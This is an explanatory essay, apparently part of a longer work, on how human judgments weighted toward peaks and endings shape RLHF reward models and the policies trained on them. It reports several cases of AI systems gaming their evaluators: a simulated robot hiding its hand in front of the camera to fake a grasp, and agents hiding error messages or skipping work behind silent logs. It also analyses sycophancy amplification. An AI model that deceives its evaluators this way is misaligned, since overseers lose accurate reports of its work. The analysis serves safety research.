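The timing of a harm also affects the score. If the robot broke the bowl in the last step, it would score −6 instead of −3. So a policy that cannot avoid a serious harm, but can choose when it happens, scores higher by causing it early. Getting the harm over with early might be good practice for a dentist, but it is bad for a robot to break the bowl early if waiting would have given someone time to move it.

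### Planning with a clock and a running peak

To maximize the true return over a fixed number of steps, a policy needs only the current state and the number of steps remaining. The return already earned doesn't matter, because later actions can't change it. To maximize H, the policy also needs the running peak, which is the highest quality it has reached so far. The table shows how much H rises when the robot raises the quality of one step from 6 to 10 in the ten-step task, with a = b = 0.4 and no later step above 10.

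| Step improved from 6 to 10 | Running peak is 6 | Running peak is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A middle step | 1.68 | 0.08 |
| The last step | 3.28 | 1.68 |

The improvement adds 4 to the true return in every case, but the gain under H is about 40 times larger in the bottom left of the table than in the top right. To score best under H, a robot with enough battery for one excellent step should save it for the end. If it has already had an excellent step, it gains almost nothing from doing well again before the last step, so it can put in less effort until then.

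We can find the best policy by working backwards from the end. Let q be the quality of the current step, s the state, s′ the next state, m the running peak and T the number of steps. To keep the formula simple, let all qualities lie between 0 and 10, so that m starts at 0. V is the most that the policy can still expect to add to H. At the last step:

V_T(s, m) = the maximum over actions of E[a × max(0, q − m) + b × q + (1 − a − b) × q/T]

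At every earlier step t:

V_t(s, m) = the maximum over actions of E[a × max(0, q − m) + (1 − a − b) × q/T + V_(t+1)(s′, max(m, q))]

E is the average over random outcomes. The first term counts only the amount by which a step exceeds the running peak. If a run reaches 6 and later 10, the term adds 6 and then 4, which sum to the peak of 10. The end term, b × q, appears only at the last step, so the policy needs a clock. The remaining weight is on the mean, so it applies equally to every step. Starting from the last step, one calculates V for every state and running peak, then uses those values to choose the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

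This is a case of a general method from *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024), which turns a goal that isn't a sum of rewards into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The method adds a summary of the past to the state and rewards the policy at each step for the change in its score. Nägele and colleagues prove that any policy has the same expected return in both versions, so standard algorithms can look for the best one. For a maximum, the summary is the running maximum. For a mean over a run of unknown length, it is the running sum and the number of steps so far. A policy that can add a tail or stop early would also need that sum and step count.

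An agent that doesn't keep track of the highest reward so far can choose the wrong plan. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives an example in which only the highest reward counts. The first action always earns 6. The agent can then take a risky gamble that pays 12 or 0 with equal probability, or a safer one that pays 9 or 7. Because the agent already has 6, its highest reward after the risky gamble is 12 or 6, which averages 9, while the safer gamble averages 8. Without the 6, the safer gamble would be better, averaging 8 against 6. An earlier method, in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020), takes the larger of the immediate reward and the *expected* value of what follows, and doesn't carry the highest reward forward. It therefore values the risky plan at 6 and the safer plan at 8, and wrongly picks the safer one. The method is correct when neither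 the environment nor the policy involves chance.

The example also shows that weighting peaks can encourage gambling. A good result may set a new peak, while a bad result in the middle of a run lowers the score only through its small share of the mean. A serious harm, however, can itself set the peak, and similar harms later in the run then leave that peak unchanged. If the peak and end are weighted equally and the mean is ignored, the robot that has broken the bowl can break another like it mid-run without lowering its score further.

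Standard algorithms can learn to pursue goals of this kind. Nägele and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, penalizing only its highest speed during the descent. It consistently found a better trade-off between top speed and the other landing rewards than an agent that was penalized for its speed at every step. The first agent's penalty came directly from a formula, however, and its state included the running maximum. An ordinary policy may have to infer the running peak from its memory or observations, and may lack information about when the run will end.

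Researchers could test for this dependence on the past by putting a policy in the same state, with the same number of steps left, after runs that differed only in their best moment. A policy that maximized the true return would have no reason to behave differently, unless that moment helped predict what would happen next. A policy that had learned to maximize H might work less carefully after the run with the better peak.

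### When the weighting does no damage

For runs of a fixed length, making any step better never lowers H. So if the robot can do every step as well as possible without making another step worse, doing so earns both the highest score and the highest true return. For this to be the only best policy, H must give the mean some weight. Otherwise, the robot gets the same score whether or not it works well in the middle.

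Favouring the end does damage only if the middle and the end draw on the same limited effort, time or other resource, and even then it may do none. Suppose the robot has 60 units of effort, and each unit adds one unit of quality at any step. It would score 6 if it spread them evenly, and 9.2 if it put 10 into the last step and 50 into the rest. Total quality is 60 either way, so the household loses nothing.

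The household starts to lose when the robot gives up more than one unit of quality elsewhere for each unit it gains at the end. The robot that worked at quality 2 and finished with a 10 gave up 36 units over nine steps to gain 4 in the last, a ratio of nine to one. That trade lowers the true return but raises the score under H, which would rise at any ratio up to 41 to one. Such ratios seem plausible where the last improvements take the most time, as when polishing one glass until it shines takes as long as washing several.

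Sometimes a good ending depends on a good middle. The robot can't leave a clear table if it hasn't removed the plates, so an evaluator who cares about the final state gives it a reason to remove them. But that evaluator gives it no reason to avoid problems that don't show in the final state, such as wasting water or frightening the cat.

None of this helps if the policy can choose when to stop. Even if the robot that quit after its step of quality 9 had plenty of time and battery left for the three routine steps, doing them would have lowered its score.

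## How weighted judgments pass through the reward model to the policy

The learned reward may keep, lose or distort the extra weight that people give to peaks and endings. To affect the policy, training then has to make the runs with the highest learned reward more common. Simple calculations show what to expect at each stage, but experiments have tested only parts of the process.

### End-weighted judgments of short clips

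The usual reward model is additive, and Bewley and Lecue point out that summing per-step rewards lets a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm train the policy. The model has no information about where a step falls in the clip, so it can't represent a rule such as "the last step of the clip counts more". What the model learns from people who follow that rule depends on how the software cuts the clips.

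The next few results are derivations, not experimental findings. Suppose people score a clip with the formula for H, with b = 0.4 and a = 0, so that the last step supplies 40% of the score and the mean supplies the rest. In a five-step clip, the last step has a weight of 0.4 + 0.6/5 = 0.52, and each of the others has 0.12. Now suppose the software cuts each clip from a ten-step run, starting at a random point. The first four steps of the run never come last in a clip, so their weight is always 0.12. The fifth step is equally likely to land in any position, so its average weight is 0.2. The tenth step can only come last, so its weight is always 0.52.

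If the quality of each step varies independently, and the reward model can detect each step's position in the run, the additive reward that best fits these scores by least squares multiplies each step's quality by that step's average weight. A unit of quality then adds 2.6 times as much reward in the last step as in the fifth. If people judged whole ten-step runs by the same rule, the last step would always have a weight of 0.46 and every other step 0.06, so the ratio would be 7.7.

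Cutting clips at random therefore averages out much of the end-weighting, especially when runs are much longer than clips. In the ten-step runs, eight of the ten steps still have unusual weights, but if the software cuts 50-step clips from a 1,000-step run, only the first 49 and last 49 steps do. The reward model also gets little data about the last step, which appears in only one of the 951 possible clips, while a step in the middle appears in 50. A tidy final scene could still get too much reward, because straightened chairs usually appear late in a run and so late in a clip. If the robot sometimes straightens them halfway through, the reward model averages over both cases.

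Random cutting doesn't remove the sound reasons for caring about how a clip ends. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is the sum of the regrets of its steps, because the value of the state after one step cancels with the value of the state before the next. In the earlier pair of clips, fumbling the spoon has a regret of 1 and leaving the tray over the edge has a regret of 3. An additive model can learn both penalties and assign each to the step that caused it, wherever that step falls in the clip. So if people judge clips by regret, as Knox and colleagues propose, the model can still learn their concern for what happens next after random cutting, while mostly not learning a bias towards the last position.

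Developers of language models usually lack this protection, because human evaluators and the reward model both judge whole responses. If evaluators tend to prefer responses with an impressive last paragraph, the reward model can learn that preference directly.

### Peak-weighted judgments and repetition

Cutting clips at random doesn't average out peak-weighting, because a striking step is the peak of its clip wherever it falls. An additive reward model distorts peak-weighting by giving the bonus again each time the striking step recurs.

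Suppose evaluators score ten-step clips with a = 0.4 and b = 0. Routine steps have quality 2, and a flourish, such as smoothly sweeping a plate into the rack, has quality 10. A clip with no flourish scores 2. One flourish raises the score to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2.8 = 5.68, but a second raises it only to 6.16 because the peak is already 10. If hardly any clips in the training data contain more than one flourish, an additive model can fit the scores by adding 3.68 for each flourish, even though evaluators would add only 0.48 for the second. For a clip with five flourishes, the model predicts 20.4, while evaluators would give 7.6.

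The additive model thus overvalues each repeat nearly eightfold. A policy trained on it would give up far too much routine work to fit in another flourish. Evaluators wouldn't approve of the result, so most of this error lies in the gap between judged score and learned reward. New comparisons would expose the error, as they did with the endless volleys in Pong, but couldn't fully remove it, because an additive model must give every flourish the same value, while the evaluator's score rises by 3.68 for a single flourish and by an average of 1.12 each for five.

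A reward model that takes the history as input can avoid this by giving a large reward for the first flourish and little for the next, as in the planning formula that counts only how far a step exceeds the running peak.

### Reward models that read the history

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, built such a model, partly because people are sensitive to remarkable moments. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and replaces the plain sum in the comparison formula with:

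score of a clip = Σ w_t × r_t

Here r_t is the reward for step t and can depend on everything in the clip up to that point. The weight w_t can depend on the whole clip, including later steps, and the weights in a clip add up to one.

Kim and colleagues compared randomly chosen pairs of clips themselves and used their choices to train policies. In four maze tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, policies trained with their weighted, history-based reward model scored 49 on average, compared with 59 for policies trained on the tasks' actual reward. Policies trained with a history-based network without the weights averaged 24, and those trained with an additive model that used only the current state and action averaged 20. On robot-arm tasks, the weighted model led the additive one by only 75 to 73. With 300 comparisons, the weighted model could also be used to train a one-legged robot to do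 double backflips, while the additive model could not. That task requires memory because the reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned.

The learned weights spiked at critical events, such as the robot turning towards the goal or flipping onto its back. This suggests that adding up every moment with equal weight doesn't fully capture how real people judge, but not that their judgments were biased. A turn towards the goal may deserve extra weight because of what it leads to.

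Kim and colleagues use the weights w_t only to fit the comparisons, and train the policy on r_t alone. This design implies that a bias towards the last position in a clip should largely disappear, though nobody seems to have tested this. The network could fit such a bias by putting a large weight on the last step, but the policy never receives that weight. It could also make r_t larger in the last position, but then every step would get the same boost. This is because Kim and colleagues score each step for the policy by feeding in a fixed number of recent steps and reading off the reward for the newest one, so every step is scored in the last position. However, a bonus tied to what good endings look like, such as a smooth tablecloth, could survive in r_t.

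The fixed window also limits how well the reward model can avoid rewarding repetition. If the window covers 50 steps, a robot that repeats its flourish every 51 steps could earn the bonus for a new peak each time. In the main experiments, the policy's input was only the current state, which might not show whether the robot had already earned the bonus.

Other methods could strengthen the weighting. Because many reward functions fit the same comparisons, *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) proposes a method that favours those giving more credit to the states that probably attracted attention and so influenced the choice. The method should speed up learning when people notice what matters, but it would also give more reward to a flourish that people notice only because it is vivid.

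### How optimization changes the rate of a behaviour

Once the learned reward favours staged endings, how much more common they become depends on how often they occurred initially and how strongly training optimises for the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a formula for this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They developed it to explain why language models often become more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with a user's false belief, but it applies to any behaviour.

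Suppose training maximizes the average reward r minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and let the penalty have weight 1/κ. A larger κ (kappa) means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each response is its old probability multiplied by e^(κr) and divided by a constant, Z, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Let g be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

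change in the rate of the behaviour = Cov(g, e^(κr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance under the starting policy. It is positive if responses with the behaviour have a higher average value of e^(κr) than responses without it. So the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it goes along with high exponentiated reward before training begins. If p is the starting rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(κr) with and without the behaviour, the same result becomes:

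change in the rate = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

We can apply this to the robot by treating the starting position as the prompt and the whole run as the response. This works only if chance has little effect on the run, because training can change the robot's actions but not chance events. In the ten-step example with a = b = 0.4, the staged run scored 8.56 and the steady run 6, a gap of 2.56. If the reward model reproduced that gap, the comparison formula (with its own β equal to 1) would predict that people pick the staged run about 93% of the time.

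Suppose the starting policy stages its ending in 5% of runs and works steadily in the rest. If we set the steady run's reward to zero and κ = 1, then m₁ = e^2.56 = 12.94, m₀ = 1 and Z = 0.05 × 12.94 + 0.95 = 1.60. The share of runs with staged endings rises by 0.05 × 0.95 × 11.94/1.60 = 0.355, from 5% to about 41%.

| Optimization strength κ | Staged runs | Average judged score | Average true return |
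|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 5% | 6.13 | 58.4 |
| 1 | 41% | 7.04 | 47.0 |
| 2 | 90% | 8.30 | 31.3 |

The judged score improves throughout, while the true return falls by almost half. These figures come from an invented example and depend on the learned reward preserving the gap. If random clips halved the gap to 1.28, the rate at κ = 1 would be 16%.

The exponential gives rare, very high rewards a large influence. Suppose nine in ten staged endings are clumsy and score 4, while the tenth scores 10. Their average of 4.6 is below the steady run's 6. At κ = 0.1, staging falls from 5% to 4.5%. At κ = 1, it rises to 23%, almost entirely because of the few endings that score 10. Shapira and colleagues show that for weak enough optimization, the direction of the change depends only on the difference in average reward, and that strong optimization can reverse it. A developer who checked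 for staging after light training could therefore conclude that the reward discourages it, then see it spread as training continued.

#### Choosing the best of several attempts

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy at all. In *best-of-N* selection, the system produces N candidates and returns the one with the highest reward. Let U be the proportion of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. If no two candidates tie, then:

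change in the rate of the behaviour = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

As N grows, U^(N−1) shrinks towards zero for all but the highest-scoring responses. If every staged run scores above every steady one, a best-of-16 system returns a staged run whenever at least one of the 16 candidates is staged. If each candidate has a 5% chance of being staged, this happens with probability 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%.

Best-of-16 selection depends only on how the runs rank, so halving the score gap between staged runs and the others would make no difference as long as staged runs still scored higher. Random clips would help only if they changed the order of some runs.

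#### When the starting rate is zero

If the starting policy never stages an ending, p is zero and the formula predicts no change at any strength. This idealized training only changes the probabilities of responses the policy can already produce, and selection can only pick from the responses it generates.

A very low rate of staged runs protects less against training than against best-of-N selection. Suppose one run in 100,000 is staged. The ideal trained policy would stage half its runs at κ = 4.5, since e^(4.5 × 2.56) is about 100,000. Best-of-N selection would need about 69,000 candidates to reach the same rate.

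In practice, behaviour that starts with zero probability can also emerge during training. The formula compares the start of training with its ideal end, whereas real algorithms change the policy in small steps and collect new runs as they go. A robot that never stages a full ending may sometimes do slightly better in its last step by doing slightly worse in an earlier one. If training rewards that, the new policy will produce more extreme versions, which training can then reinforce. Because the network uses the same parameters in many situations, it may also produce behaviour that never appeared before. The robot is much less likely to reach the full ending through these small steps if the intermediate versions score worse than steady work.

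### Testing the formula on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues first measured how often reward models favour agreement with a false belief. They used questions with known answers and added pressure from the user, such as a wrong suggestion or a follow-up message doubting the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The responses that agreed had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

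They then divided the prompts by which kind of response the reward favoured, and applied best-of-N selection to a different model's responses. Sycophancy increased with N where the reward favoured agreement and decreased where it favoured correction. A model trained by reinforcement learning on a learned reward was also more sycophantic across all the prompts than a version without that training.

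So the reward gap predicted the direction of the change in actual language models. The experiments are direct evidence about amplification but only indirect evidence about staging, because they didn't involve peaks or endings and the researchers didn't create the gaps by giving evaluators a known bias.

Such a gap in average reward between responses with and without the behaviour can come only from comparisons that pair one of each. If the comparison formula describes people's choices correctly, the average reward favours the behaviour exactly when the average log-odds of choosing it in these mixed pairs are positive. For the robot, researchers could check this before training by collecting pairs of one staged run and one steady run. A simple count of wins could mislead, because lopsided choices have a lot of influence on the average log-odds. People might slightly prefer the staged run in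 most pairs but reject it so firmly in a few that the average is negative.

#### A minimal correction

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops a behaviour from increasing. It subtracts a penalty from every response that shows the behaviour:

penalty = the larger of 0 and (1/κ) × ln(m₁/m₀)

Training with this penalty produces the policy closest, in KL divergence, to the one that training without it would have produced, among all policies that keep the behaviour at or below its starting rate. In the example, the penalty equals the gap of 2.56, and staging stays at 5%.

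The correction needs a reliable detector. For sycophancy, that could be another language model that judges whether a response agrees with the user. Staged endings would be harder to detect, because good work also produces tidy endings. The detector would need to compare the ending with the rest of the run, or the penalty would discourage finishing well. Any detector will also miss some cases, and training could then favour the kinds of staging it misses. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They did not test their correction in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

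### Peak-seeking with a correct reward

*Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (Veselý, Todorov and colleagues, 2026) found that some learning algorithms can overvalue reward peaks even when the reward is correct. So a policy that favours striking moments may not have learned to do so from biased judgments.

One experiment used a task with two doors, each leading to a path of ten steps. The steady path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The peaked path gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the other steps. With later rewards discounted by 5% per step, the steady path is worth 16.05 and the peaked path 12.81. A small neural network learned to estimate these values from 1,000 episodes in which the agent chose at random.

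The algorithm used *eligibility traces*, which let a reward update the estimated values of states visited earlier. A setting called λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, controls how far back these updates reach. For values of λ between about 0.15 and 0.50, the network assigned a higher value to the peaked path than to the steady one. Veselý and colleagues attribute this to the large reward, which suddenly changes parameters that the network uses for both paths. The reversal disappeared when they used RMSprop, an optimizer that scales down updates to parameters whose recent gradients have been large.

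The result comes from a single toy task, in which the network estimated values without learning a policy. Some of the preference might also come from the peak's position rather than its size. The loss function multiplies the error at step t by λ^t, so at λ = 0.4 an error nine steps into the path counts for less than a thousandth of one at the start. The peak comes early, where the network learns quickly, while much of the steady path's reward comes later. Moving the peak to the eighth step would help to separate the effects of position and size.

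This cause probably matters less in experiments that use Adam, a common optimizer that scales updates similarly to RMSprop, although Veselý and colleagues tested only RMSprop. Researchers who find a policy chasing peaks can check for this cause by training the same algorithm on the true reward. If the policy still chases peaks, the evaluators' judgments can't be the cause.

### The closest existing test

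As with real judgments, nobody seems to have trained a policy on simulated peak- or end-weighted judgments and then measured how well it behaved outside the peak and the end. The nearest experiment uses the "myopic" simulated evaluator from *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for learning from comparisons by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021). They reasoned that people may remember the end of a clip best, so this evaluator multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.

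Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, trained policies with this evaluator and with an unbiased one that adds up the true rewards. They compared their own training method, RIME, with PEBBLE and MRN. The table shows means and standard deviations over five runs. Walker and Quadruped are walking tasks scored by true return, and Hammer is a robot-arm task scored by success rate.

| Task | Method | Unbiased evaluator | End-weighted evaluator |
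|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | PEBBLE | 877 ± 44 | 763 ± 166 |
| Walker | MRN | 914 ± 52 | 882 ± 20 |
| Walker | RIME | 959 ± 3 | 952 ± 2 |
| Quadruped | PEBBLE | 620 ± 194 | 623 ± 200 |
| Quadruped | MRN | 683 ± 182 | 526 ± 234 |
| Quadruped | RIME | 678 ± 33 | 688 ± 131 |
| Hammer | PEBBLE | 37 ± 45 | 48 ± 40 |
| Hammer | MRN | 67 ± 40 | 42 ± 34 |
| Hammer | RIME | 56 ± 27 | 71 ± 39 |

In a fourth task, pressing a button, every method succeeded almost every time with either evaluator. In the other tasks, results were worse with end-weighting in five of the nine comparisons and better in four. Only RIME's difference on Walker is large compared with the variation between runs, and it is less than 1% of the return.

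This doesn't show that end-weighting is harmless. An additive reward model learned from the evaluator's judgments of clips cut from longer runs, and this combination should average out most of the weighting. Walking also offers little opportunity for staging, since a robot that walks well at one moment is usually well placed to walk well at the next. Cheng and colleagues reported only total return or success, which might not reveal that a policy had moved its effort from the middle to the end.

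RIME's good results on Walker don't suggest that it can filter out a bias either. RIME discards or reverses comparisons that conflict sharply with its reward model's predictions. This helps with random mistakes, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions. But a consistent preference for good endings is a general pattern, so the reward model could learn it early, and RIME would then keep the comparisons that fit it.

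Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a robot learning to do backflips. The students' choices disagreed with an expert-written reward function in nearly 40% of cases. The researchers treated these disagreements as noise, but anyone with the clips could check whether the students tended to favour the clip with the better ending or the more dramatic moment in these cases. This would be a simple first test of whether real comparisons contain the bias, but it wouldn't show how the bias affects a policy.

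### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The experiment needs a task in which researchers know the true quality of every step, all runs have the same length, and doing better at the end requires doing worse earlier. Controlling a simulated robot with a limited battery would work. All policies should start from the same point and occasionally stage their endings, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the behaviour happens to emerge during training.

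Researchers would then independently vary the strength of optimization, from none to strong, and the weighting of the judgments, using three simulated evaluators. One would take the plain mean, one would add weight to the end, and one would add weight to the peak. In every condition, the main measurement would be the average true quality of each run, excluding its last step and its best step.

In the ten-step example, the staged run's best step is also its last, so the average quality of the other nine steps gives a rough prediction. That average is 5.8 under the starting policy. It would fall to 4.4 at κ = 1 and 2.4 at κ = 2 if the reward reproduced the judgments with a = b = 0.4, but would rise to almost 6 at both strengths if the reward reproduced the plain mean. A decline under every evaluator would suggest a general fault in the reward model or the algorithm. Any extra decline under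 the weighted evaluators that grew with optimization would be due to the weighting.

Several additions would show where in the process the effect arises:

- Using whole runs in some conditions and random clips in others would test whether cutting averages out the end-weighting.
- An additive reward model should encourage repeated flourishes after peak-weighted judgments, and a history-based one should do so less.
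- Training on the true reward would reveal any bias in the learning algorithm.
- New evaluators could judge the final policies' runs. If they also approved of the staged ones, the error would be in the judgments and not only in the reward model.

Simulated evaluators can show that a given weighting would cause damage, but not that people weight runs that way. A second version of the experiment could use two groups of people watching the same runs. One group would rate every step as it happened, and researchers would add up the ratings. The other would give each run a single rating afterwards. Researchers would then train a reward model on each group's ratings and a policy on each reward model. Any difference between the policies would come from real judgments, though it might not be due to memory alone, because rating every step might change what people notice.

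The experiment would also need more runs than Cheng and colleagues used, or a less variable task. If returns varied as much between runs as PEBBLE's did on Quadruped, detecting a 10% difference in return with 80% probability would take well over a hundred training runs per condition. Five would be enough if they varied as little as RIME's did on Walker.

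## Behaviour the evaluator cannot see or check

Someone who ignores the middle of the table-clearing robot's run may give it the same mark as someone who left the room and returned for the end. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about experiments by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that learned to exploit an evaluator's limited view. It was being trained to grasp objects, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

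The camera produced a flat image, in which a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand grasping it. If evaluators can't tell the two apart, both earn the same reward, and training doesn't favour grasping, which is harder. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The post doesn't report how often the trick occurred or how many people it fooled.

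### Judging from partial observations

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF rewards when evaluators see only part of what happens. This is common, as when a user rates a chat assistant's answer without opening the web pages the assistant read.

In their model, the policy sees the full state of its environment at every step, while the evaluator sees only an observation of it. Two states can produce the same observation, as the two positions of the robot hand did. From the observations, the evaluator forms a belief, which gives a probability to each trajectory that might have taken place. The judged score is the expected return under that belief:

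judged score = Σ B(trajectory | observations) × G(trajectory)

G is the true return, B is the probability the evaluator assigns to a trajectory after seeing the observations, and the sum covers all possible trajectories. Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 and a fake one is worth 0. An evaluator who sees what looks like a grasp and is 90% sure it's real will score the run at 9, whether the grasp was real or fake. B can be any set of probabilities, so the theory covers gullible and suspicious evaluators as well as ideal reasoners.

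When this evaluator compares two runs, the log-odds of their choice, divided by β, equal the difference between the runs' judged scores rather than their true returns. With unlimited comparisons, a developer who wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything will therefore learn the judged score of every run, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. The best policy under this learned reward is the one with the highest average judged score. The same reasoning applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

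The result requires each state to produce the same observation every time. It also allows the learned reward to give any score to any trajectory, which an additive reward model can't always do. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't calculate expected returns, and that in a complex environment they form beliefs about a few features instead of whole trajectories. They regard their assumptions as optimistic and expect the problems with real evaluators to be at least as bad.

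### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator with a partial view can err in either direction. For a single run, Lang and colleagues define:

overestimation error = the larger of 0 and (judged score − true return)

underestimation error = the larger of 0 and (true return − judged score)

For any run, at least one of the overestimation and underestimation errors is zero. A policy's errors are averages over its runs, so both can be above zero if the evaluator overrates some runs and underrates others.

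*Deceptive inflation* occurs when a policy has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher average judged score than the truly optimal policy. The policy looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more.

*Overjustification* means that a policy has a lower average underestimation error than the truly optimal policy, but also a lower true return. It sacrifices too much return to give the evaluator a more accurate impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan the next steps. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor learns more about it, but there is no time left to plan.

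By the main theorem, if RLHF settles on the wrong policy, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Let π* be a policy with the highest average true return, and π_obs a policy with the highest average judged score. Suppose that observations are deterministic, that π* doesn't have the highest average judged score, and that π_obs doesn't have the highest average true return. Then π_obs must show at least one of the two behaviours relative to π*.

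The proof has four steps:

1. For any run, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the judged score minus the true return. The same holds for a policy's averages.
2. π_obs has a higher average judged score than π* and a lower average true return. The gap between judged score and true return is therefore larger for π_obs.
3. By step 1, the gap can be larger only if π_obs has more overestimation error than π*, less underestimation error, or both.
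4. More overestimation error, together with the higher judged score, is deceptive inflation. Less underestimation error, together with the lower true return, is overjustification.

The theorem doesn't specify the size of the loss, and neither definition requires the policy to have any intent. Overestimation alone doesn't show that training has gone wrong. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which the evaluator overestimates a learned policy that is optimal, and another in which the evaluator underestimates one that is suboptimal.

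### Hidden errors and verbose logs

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs software for a user who sees only the log. In one example, the agent installs drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on the card. Success adds another 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the command in a way that discards error messages, so that the log shows a success but not a failure. The user dislikes hidden failures, so the figures below subtract an extra point for each one.

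If only the drivers appear in the log, the user can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. The probability that the user assigns to a hidden failure is p_hide. The table shows average scores when half of all attempts succeed.

| After installing the drivers | True return | Judged score, p_hide = 0.5 | Judged score, p_hide = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
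| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

When p_hide is 0.5, hiding errors gets the highest score from the user. A run with a hidden failure is really worth −5, but the user scores its log at −2, halfway between −5 and the 1 the agent would have got by stopping. A more suspicious user can prevent this deceptive inflation, because logging errors scores best once p_hide exceeds 5/6.

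Suspicion causes a different problem when installation rarely works. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the best policy is to stop after the drivers and earn 1, since trying CUDA and logging errors averages −2.5. But a user with p_hide at 0.9 gives a score of −4.4 to the log of an agent that stopped. Because that is lower than −2.5, RLHF favours an attempt that will probably fail, which is a case of overjustification.

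In this example, RLHF never selects the policy that stops, however suspicious the evaluator is. To the evaluator, an attempt with hidden errors looks the same as stopping if it fails and better if it succeeds, so its average judged score is always higher.

The other example involves logs with too much detail. After installing Python, the agent can try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success scores 5 and failure scores −1. A failure always appears in the log, but by default a success leaves no message, so it looks the same as skipping the installation. A verbose option records the success, but the user dislikes the extra text, which lowers the score by 1. The next table covers only the NumPy stage, and half of attempts again succeed. When the log has no message about NumPy, the trusting user is 90% sure that it is installed, and the suspicious user is 10% sure.

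| After installing Python | True return | Judged score, trusting user | Judged score, suspicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install with default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An agent trained with RLHF skips the work when the user is trusting and produces a verbose log when the user is suspicious. The default installation is best for both users, but it never gets the highest judged score at any level of trust. A silent log gets the same score whether or not the agent did the work, and attempting the work risks a visible failure.

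#### Simulations and a partial remedy

To test these calculations, Lang and colleagues fitted a reward for each state to a simulated user's choice probabilities, then computed the best policy under that reward. They repeated this with different beliefs and penalties. In the CUDA example, the policy switched between hiding and logging errors exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy results also matched, except in four settings where the policy chose the verbose log but the theory predicted skipping.

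The exceptions may be due to the form of the fitted reward, which added up a fixed reward for each state. Such a sum can reproduce the judged scores exactly in the CUDA example but not in the NumPy example, because installing Python would have to be worth more in a run that ended silently than in one that ended with a visible failure.

Lang and colleagues also trained reward models that accounted for the simulated user's exact beliefs. In four settings where ordinary RLHF had chosen a suboptimal policy, this method found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid CUDA errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the command discards errors, so the user's choices reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward model can fit those choices perfectly while greatly overvaluing successes where errors are hidden. The theory predicts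 the same ambiguity in one of the three settings that worked, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

If there is no such ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs provably cause only small errors in the learned return. But nobody knows a real person's beliefs as precisely as these experiments require.

Sometimes no way of choosing between runs would lead to the right policy, as another of their examples shows. In a version with the household robot, the robot can wash glasses in two ways. Hot water gets them properly clean but occasionally cracks one, while a cold rinse leaves them looking just as clean and never cracks any. Suppose hot water is better on average. An evaluator who can't see the difference in cleanliness must give intact glasses the same score whichever way they were washed. If they prefer intact glasses to cracked ones, they will favour the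 cold rinse because it always leaves the glasses intact. Preferring cracked glasses would not help either.

A policy may even hide bad luck. In another example, some runs start in a bad state, and the policy can collect a useful reward only by taking a route that reveals where it started. If the start was bad enough, RLHF favours a policy that gives up the reward to keep the evaluator unsure about the starting state.

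### An evaluator who sees only the end

This theory can also describe an evaluator who gives all the weight to the ending. Suppose the evaluator's observations are blank until the last step, which they see clearly, and they imagine the earlier steps. For this case to fit Lang and colleagues' model, the state must include the step number, so that what the evaluator sees can depend on it.

Take the steady robot (quality 6 throughout) and the one with the staged ending (quality 2, then a final 10), whose true returns are 60 and 28. The scores they get depend on how the evaluator fills in the first nine steps:

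| What the evaluator imagines | Steady robot | Robot with staged ending |
|---|---|---|
| Every step was as good as the last | 60 | 100 |
| Every earlier step had quality 5 | 51 | 55 |
| What really happened | 60 | 28 |

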